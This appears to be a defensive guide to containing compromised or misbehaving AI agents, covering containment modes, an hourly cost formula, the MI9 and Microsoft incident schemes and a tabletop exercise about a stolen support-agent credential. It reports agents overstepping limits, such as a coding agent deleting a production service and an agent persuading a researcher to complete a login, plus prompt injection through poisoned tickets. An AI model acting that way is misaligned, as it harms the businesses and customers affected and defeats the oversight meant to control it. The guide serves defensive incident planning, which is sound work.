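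In their example, SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. The employee who prompted it works on regional accounts and has no assignment that needs the document. The employee must first confirm that the request was intended, then get approval from the team that owns the data. If the employee fails these challenges and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains the employee as well as interrupting the agent.

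Both challenges need to go to a person, because an agent could easily pass a test that only asked for a justification. A security key is a much better check, as long as the agent can't get it touched by someone who doesn't know why they are doing it. This check would have failed in the Microsoft test where an agent persuaded a researcher to complete a login.

The shop could treat a single unusual refund as a challenge, which the employee handling the ticket can clear by checking the order. Read-only operation after an unexplained change to customer records should be a containment, as should a full disable, and neither the agent nor the staff who use it should be able to lift a containment. The head of customer support has 240 tickets waiting and a strong incentive to believe the problem is over, so the approver should be someone in security who isn't responsible for the backlog. CoSAI goes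 further and calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery.

Valente and Zalewski expect software to make nearly all containment decisions, with people reviewing only a tiny share. They are describing a vision and give no error rates, so it's hard to say how many innocent employees and agents this would lock out. An automatic block is still easier to defend than an automatic release, because a mistaken block loses some hours of work and a mistaken release can restart the theft. The person who approves releases therefore has to be reachable. If the shop names only one approver and that person is on a plane, staff will look for a way around the block, so it should name a deputy with the same authority.

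## Choosing a mode and changing it during an incident

Someone at the shop has to pick a mode within minutes, usually before anyone knows what caused the odd refunds. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) describes AWS customers whose improvised containment does more damage than the attacker. They kill an agent and corrupt another system's data, or roll back a model and break the services that depend on it. Saul runs AWS's incident-response team for customers, so he has presumably seen many such cases, though his slides give no counts. He recommends preparing a decision tree for each component. It should record what the component does for the business, how to contain it, the consequences of each option and who has the authority to accept them.

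For the support agent, the tree can be six questions, asked in this order:

1. Who holds the credential?
2. Can anyone undo the next act?
3. Is reading itself harmful?
4. How fast is harm arriving?
5. What does an outage cost?
6. Is anyone on duty?

The question of what an outage would cost comes late because it is the easiest to answer, and a team that starts with it will probably persuade itself to wait. The head of customer support can give a figure in a minute, but nobody will know for weeks what a copied customer list is worth to a thief.

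### Answering the questions

If an outsider may have a copy of the payment credential, the shop has to block it at the payment provider or revoke it. The shop can then choose the agent's mode separately. Comparing the two refund logs will often show whether there is a thief, and the shop should assume there is one until someone has compared them. If the agent has its own credential, replacing it unnecessarily takes a few minutes of work.

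The shop should ask whether the agent's next action could be undone, because the damage so far can be misleading. An agent that has only mislabelled some tickets may hold a key that can export every past transaction. The shop should look up what the credential permits and base its answer on the most harmful action. If reading customer records could itself do serious harm, read-only operation is not enough, and the shop has to cut off access to the data as well.

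The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man uses similar questions to judge severity. It asks whether sensitive data leaked, whether the agent changed anything, whether the system is down or running up costs, whether the incident is still going on, and whether the agent has broad permissions. These are good questions, but none of them distinguishes a thief using the credential from an agent that has been misled.

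How quickly an incident causes damage determines whether there is time to discuss the response. In 2012 a defective trading program lost the US firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. That is almost $10 million a minute. The program was not an AI agent and nobody had hacked it, but losses at even a thousandth of that rate would reach nearly $100,000 during a ten-minute meeting. Docker, a software company, describes an Amazon coding agent that ran with an engineer's full credentials and deleted a production service before the engineer could step in. A tool for tracking cloud spending was then down for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in mainland China. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

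The loss from an outage is the work that the agent would have done and the fallback can't. That may be close to nothing at three in the morning, when tickets can wait a few hours, but in the week before Christmas it could mean hundreds of customers without an answer.

Whoever is on duty must have the authority to act. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which the security team spots a misused credential, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. The training organisation SANS suggests asking how long it would take to rotate every credential, and when the organisation last actually did so. An organisation that has never tried doesn't know how long a full disable would take.

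Operators will have to choose a mode with incomplete information. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts AI systems by whether operators can observe them and whether they can control them. Operators who have control but poor visibility tend to respond excessively, for instance by suspending a whole system because they cannot tell which part is at fault. An excessive response is the safer mistake when a payment credential is involved, but an organization that responds this way every week should spend money on better logs.

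| What the answers show | Starting choice |
|---|---|
| An outsider has the credential, or may have it | Block or revoke it at the target system, then choose a mode for the agent |
| The agent is misusing one known operation | Disable that tool or scope |
| The agent may be misled, nobody knows which requests are bad, and reviewers have time | Human approval |
| Records are changing, and reading them does little harm | Read-only operation |
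| Reading is harmful, and nobody knows which data is at risk | Full disable |
| The evidence is weak, staff can undo the agent's acts, and detection is fast | Observation |

### Why the modes are not a ladder

One mode is stricter than another only if it forbids everything the other forbids. By that test, observation is the loosest mode and full disable the strictest, but the three between them have no fixed order. In read-only operation, for example, the support agent can look up accounts but cannot send messages. After a suspected data leak, the shop disables account lookup but still lets the agent send standard replies. An operator who switched from one of these modes to the other, expecting it to be stricter, would restore some of the agent's access during an incident.

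The modes can also be combined, because each is a list of settings, one for every operation. Suppose the shop finds forty changed addresses and a few odd refunds on the same morning. It can make the customer database read-only, send refunds to a reviewer, cap account lookups and record everything in more detail, all at the same time. For an agent that misuses its tools, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man likewise combines limits on the tools with approval for high-impact actions and new credentials for the agent's connectors.

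When two restrictions give different settings for the same operation, the stricter should apply, so a denial overrides an approval requirement, and an approval requirement overrides permission. Operators can then add restrictions in any order without accidentally loosening an earlier one.

### The hourly cost of each mode

When several modes remain possible, a rough calculation can help:

expected cost per hour = B(1 − u) + pHr + c

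- B is the value of the agent's work per hour, and u is the share of it that the mode keeps.
- p is the probability that the incident is real.
- H is the harm per hour if it is real and nobody restricts the agent, and r is the share of that harm that remains under the mode.
- c is the hourly cost of any extra staff.

In this invented example, a larger shop's agent does work worth $2,000 an hour, and a real incident would do $50,000 of harm an hour. The shares below are also invented.

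| Mode | u | r | c | Cost at p = 1% | Cost at p = 10% | Cost at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1 | 1 | $0 | $500 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Read-only | 0.6 | 0.3 | $0 | $950 | $2,300 | $8,300 |
| Human approval | 0.8 | 0.15 | $300 | $775 | $1,450 | $4,450 |
| Full disable | 0 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

At 10 per cent, human approval costs $1,450, made up of $400 in lost work, $750 in expected harm (0.1 × $50,000 × 0.15) and $300 for reviewers. Observation is cheapest at 1 per cent, approval at 10 per cent and full disable at 50 per cent.

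With these figures, observation is cheapest below about 1.6 per cent, approval between there and about 17 per cent, and full disable above that. These crossover points are more useful than the individual costs because a team can choose a mode without agreeing on an exact probability. If some members estimate 5 per cent and others 12, approval is the cheapest choice either way. At 10 per cent, ten minutes of human approval costs about $240, compared with more than $800 for observation, and in that time someone may have compared the logs and revised the probability substantially up or down.

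Read-only operation is never the cheapest mode in this table, because the figures assume that reading alone can do 30 per cent of the harm (r = 0.30). If r is only 0.05, read-only costs $1,050 at a probability of 10 per cent, which is less than approval, and it is the cheapest mode from about 2 to 48 per cent. The value of r matters as much as the probability, and the shop can estimate r in advance from what the credential can read.

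The kind of incident also changes r. If a thief sends refunds straight to the provider, approval on the shop's side leaves r at 1, and the cost of approval at 10 per cent rises to $5,700. Approval is then worse than observation because the shop pays for reviewers and slows its own agent without hindering the thief. Full disable has an r of zero only if the revocation works and the thief has taken no other secrets.

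The table omits the mode that disables tools because its cost depends on whether the shop disables the right one. Suppose turning off refunds keeps 70 per cent of the agent's value. If refunds were the problem and r falls to 0.05, the mode costs $850 an hour at 10 per cent, less than any entry in the table's 10 per cent column. If the problem was account lookup and r is 0.9, the mode costs $5,100 an hour.

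The formula assumes that harm accumulates by the hour and stops when the mode changes. But a thief who has copied the customer database still has it after the shop shuts everything down. Suppose such a loss would put the shop out of business. If each alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, observation saves $275 an hour over approval, or $27,500 across a hundred one-hour alarms. On average, one of those alarms is real, and if a thief copies the database during it, the shop closes despite the savings from the other 99.

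Adding the loss to the formula as a very large number would push the answer in the right direction, but nobody can say how large that number should be. It is simpler to deal with such losses first. The shop should remove any operation whose worst single result it could not survive, however unlikely that result seems, and then use the formula to choose among the remaining modes.

### MI9 and Microsoft's severity levels

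*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of containment for agents in settings such as banks, where stopping a trading agent mid-trade can expose the bank to price changes. At the first level, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it. At the third, it loses some kinds of tools or gets read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it runs in isolation with simulated tools. The agent is terminated only if all of these measures fail.

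The planning pause has no counterpart among the five modes, though it resembles a soft stop. It would suit an agent that has drifted from its job but is halfway through a sequence of database writes. It would be a poor choice for an agent whose current task is to carry out the planted instruction.

The level depends partly on an Agency-Risk Index. The operator scores the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, such as how far it plans ahead and how long it remembers, and divides the total by 36. Agents with higher scores get stricter containment for the same violation. None of the criteria covers what the agent's credentials permit, so the shop's agent would get the same score whether its payment key can only issue refunds or can also export every transaction. Separate context factors, including financial exposure and how hard recovery would be, partly make up for this omission.

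Wang and colleagues also give an example of a decision matrix for an investment bank:

| Agent | Monitor | Restrict | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, normal market hours | Strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy | Uses an unauthorised financial instrument | Takes a position above 150% of its limit |
| Research, writing client reports | Unusual data access | Proprietary information in a client document | Tries to communicate externally |
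| Client service, standard inquiries | Takes over five minutes to respond | Language that breaks regulations | Accesses an unauthorised account |

Thresholds this concrete help because a tired employee can apply them without debate. But the matrix has no column for the planning pause, one of the four levels, so it never triggers that level. Some thresholds also come late. A trading agent at 150 per cent of its limit has already broken it, and the trading system could have enforced the limit at 100 per cent.

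MI9's own evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. MI9 had a detection rate of 99.81 per cent, compared with 93.98 and 68.52 per cent for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. It blocked 57.8 per cent of violation attempts while they were under way, so it failed to stop about two in five despite its high detection rate. The other two blocked 11.6 and 2.0 per cent.

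These results are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a real bank. A language model generated the scenarios and logs, and a language model computed the scores by following a set of rules. Wang and colleagues argue that synthetic cases let them test rare failures repeatably, but say that trials in live systems still have to follow. They did not compare the containment levels with one another, so the test provides no evidence that restricting tools works better than pausing the agent's planning, or that four levels work better than an off switch.

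Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* first classifies incidents by severity. P0 covers actual harm, such as unauthorised payments or a leak of personal data, and requires a response within an hour. P1 covers cases where harm is possible if nobody acts, such as a successful prompt injection, and requires a response within four hours. P2 covers odd behaviour without confirmed harm, and P3 covers configuration faults.

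The workflow gives inconsistent instructions for P1 incidents. In its diagram, responders use the kill switch for both P0 and P1. In the list of actions below the diagram, they use it only for P0, while for P1 they disable the affected tool or policy rule and switch the agent to read-only if they can. An operator responding to a successful prompt injection, one of the workflow's P1 examples, would therefore shut the agent down if they followed the diagram but keep it working if they followed the list. The list is the better guide when the operator knows which tool is affected. Neither helps with a failed kill switch, which is another of the workflow's P1 examples.

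Neither the diagram nor the list mentions revoking credentials. The P0 steps are to kill the agent, cut it off from the network, preserve the logs and notify people. A thief with a copied payment key could keep using it after all of them. The time limits are also too long for payments.

| Mode | Equivalent in MI9 | Equivalent in Microsoft's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Mildest level | None listed |
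| Human approval | Mildest level, for high-risk decisions | None listed |
| Read-only | Tool restriction | P1, in the action list |
| Tools disabled | Tool restriction | P1, in the action list |
| Full disable | Termination, as a last resort | P0, and P1 in the diagram |

The two schemes would treat a poisoned ticket quite differently, and official guidance doesn't yet settle how to handle one. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's report on its May workshop identifies a need for more attention to credential revocation and to containment by authorisation, which limits what an agent may do instead of isolating one machine.

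### The expired credential

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through an invented incident as a facilitator reveals it. In the exercise, a 35-person company called Ferncliff Bookings sells reservation software to hotels. Its support agent, Harbor, reads tickets, drafts replies and makes small changes, such as extending a hold on a room. Harbor's credential can read and write every hotel's data. It should have expired after ninety days, but nobody had put it on the rotation list.

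At 08:15 on a Wednesday, a hotel reports that six reservations changed overnight. The change log attributes the edits to Harbor, but the hotel has not opened a ticket in three weeks. Ten minutes later, the team finds that Harbor made 214 write calls across 19 customers between 02:40 and 03:55. All the calls have the same ticket number, from a ticket in which a hostel asked to extend its hold "and also for the other properties in my group".

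The exercise asks the room whether to stop Harbor, and gives no model answer. The six questions point to a full disable at 08:25:

- Nobody knows who holds the credential.
- Staff can correct a reservation, but they can't undo the morning of a guest who arrives to find no room.
- Reading is harmful, because the credential reaches every hotel's guest records.
- Harbor made a write call about every 21 seconds while it was active.
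- An outage means slower replies to tickets, which a small support team can probably bear for a day.
- The people who can decide are all at the table.

In the exercise, the team gets drawn into looking for the cause. At 08:35, it discovers that Ferncliff's internal API returns every customer's data if a request omits the customer's number. By 09:00, someone has noticed that the model provider released a new version the evening before, and an engineer starts preparing to go back to the old one. Either the API flaw or the new model could be the cause, but neither changes the choice of mode. Going back to the old model would leave the credential working for anyone who had it.

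Nobody asks for the interface's own access log until 09:15. It shows that at 01:10, almost ninety minutes before the ticket existed, someone used Harbor's credential from an address outside the agent's network to export the guest records of every customer. A team that began by asking who holds the credential would have wanted this log at 08:25, fifty minutes sooner, and would have known that stopping Harbor's software was not enough.

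At 09:30, the engineer who goes to revoke the credential finds two with the same name. The account of a contractor who left in the spring created the second one eleven days earlier. Rotating only the credential that Harbor uses would leave the other one working. If the access log records credentials by name alone, the team can't tell which one was used for the export.

Synergetic Solutions points out that revoking the credentials stops the harm but destroys a lead. The team can keep most of that lead by first copying the access log, the records of how both credentials were created and the contractor account's sign-in history, which should take minutes. The team should then disable the account and revoke both credentials at the same time, because revoking one would warn whoever holds the other. It can do all this without deciding whether the contractor was involved or someone else took over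 the unused account.

Meanwhile, two of the affected hotels have guests arriving that day, so someone who isn't working on the credentials should phone them to say that their bookings are wrong. An explanation of the cause can come later.

By 08:25, the guest records had been exported seven hours earlier, so no choice of mode at that point, even a full disable, could have protected them. A rule that suspended the credential on its first use from an unknown address might have protected them, if the interface applied the rule before answering the request.

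### Triggers that tighten automatically

The shop can write similar rules for its own agent. Each rule needs a signal that software can recognise without judgement, and a restriction that blocks the likely harm and little else.

| Signal | Automatic change |
|---|---|
| The payment provider logs a refund with no matching tool call | The provider blocks refunds under that credential |
| A request comes from outside the agent's network, or uses an operation the agent has never needed | The target system suspends the credential |
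| One ticket's session tries to open a second customer's account | The gateway ends the session |
| Lookups under the credential pass 1,000 in a day | The database refuses more |
| Reviewers approve most of the fake refund requests | The gateway disables refunds |
| The agent's logs stop arriving for five minutes | The gateway refuses refunds and messages |
| The agent's identity creates a credential or changes a permission | Full disable |

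The last rule is the strictest because a new credential can keep working after the shop's other containment steps. NHI Management Group, an industry body for the identities of programs, uses the same threshold. It accepts a limited pause for an agent that has read a dataset it shouldn't have, but wants every credential invalidated once an agent has created secrets or altered permissions. The security company Zenity also lists shared credentials, long-term memory and queued actions as reasons to extend containment beyond a single session.

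The rule about missing logs follows voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The person on call can mistake a monitor outage for a period without incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices also include automatically stopping the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Pausing similar agents is worth copying if an organisation runs several from the same template, since they may all have read the same poisoned text.

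A deployer can't simply adopt the whole document, though. It treats an agent that acts on a prompt injection as following instructions, so a poisoned ticket falls outside its main definition of an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects to this and notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host and the network, but not tokens and other credentials. He is right that a deployer needs to cover both prompt injections and credentials. The shop's most reliable triggers come from the payment provider's records, which the agent cannot write to.

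Anyone who learns what sets off an automatic trigger can use it to shut the agent down. For example, a customer could write tickets that push a shop's support agent towards other people's accounts until the trigger shuts it down. Ending one session affects only that customer's ticket, so customers' text should at first trigger only restrictions on their own sessions. Signals that customers can't easily produce, such as a refund with no tool call, can justify a wider block.

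False alarms also cost more when nobody is there to correct them. Suppose a trigger fires wrongly once a week at 2 a.m. and disables the agent until staff arrive at 9 a.m. If the agent's work is worth $2,000 an hour, each false alarm costs $14,000, or $728,000 a year. If one real theft a year would otherwise run for the same seven hours and do $50,000 of harm an hour, the trigger prevents $350,000 of harm, so it costs more than it saves. If the trigger pauses only refunds, and refunds are a fifth of the agent's value, the false alarms cost about $146,000 a year. The narrower trigger is worth having if the theft it stops is of refunds.

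Staff may also find ways around a trigger that interrupts them too often, the security company Check Point warns in *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish news article from ETN. Check Point says a hijacked agent needs an immediate automatic stop, because people can't react in time, but that more often an agent is merely overeager and tries to use a tool it shouldn't. Software can then block that action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no security. Check Point has an interest in the result and ran the tests in a research setting, but the approach would suit an agent that keeps trying to refund the wrong order.

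### Relaxing a restriction

Software may tighten a restriction, but only a person should relax one. Relaxing a restriction could restart a theft, and the absence of odd refunds is not evidence that the danger has passed. Once the provider blocks refunds, the odd refunds stop whether or not the thief still has the credential. A rule that restored access after six quiet hours would restore it because the block had worked. The thief's next attempt would set off the trigger again, and the shop would lose some money in every cycle.

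A restriction needs a deadline for review, or a forgotten one could last for months. When the deadline passes, the restriction should stay in place and the deputy should decide whether to relax it. The same conditions apply as for any other return of access, and the person who makes the decision should record which restriction they are lifting and why. If several restrictions overlap, lifting one must leave the others in place.

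Many organisations have assigned responsibility for taking a model offline but not for restoring it. In an example table from CoSAI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and lawyers advise. The table has no entry for bringing the model back online.

### When nobody is on duty

Observation and human approval both depend on people, so neither works when the office is empty. Under approval, refunds wait until morning. If the shop is only watching the agent, it should switch at closing time to limits that work without anyone watching, such as a $500 daily cap at the payment provider and no access to bulk exports. The switch can run on a timer because it only tightens restrictions. In the morning, an employee reviews the night's records before lifting the limits.

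The automatic rules need approval in advance. NHI Management Group recommends an approved policy that grants narrow emergency authority, supported by logged automation and tested procedures. The shop's policy could let software block a credential, end a session or pause a tool, but should not let it delete data, create credentials or lift a restriction.

An employee on call should have the same authority to tighten containment without waking a manager. Microsoft advises stopping the harm before investigating it, and making sure people feel safe to escalate. An employee who expects a reprimand for a needless shutdown will wait for more evidence, which prolongs the exposure.

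The person on call may sleep through the alarm, so the shop can set a ten-minute limit, after which the software calls the deputy and pauses refunds and messages. With the $500 cap in force, false refunds could cost at most $500 in those ten minutes. The cap doesn't protect customer data, so if the software detects a sign that someone is copying records, it should cut off the database without waiting for anyone to answer the phone.
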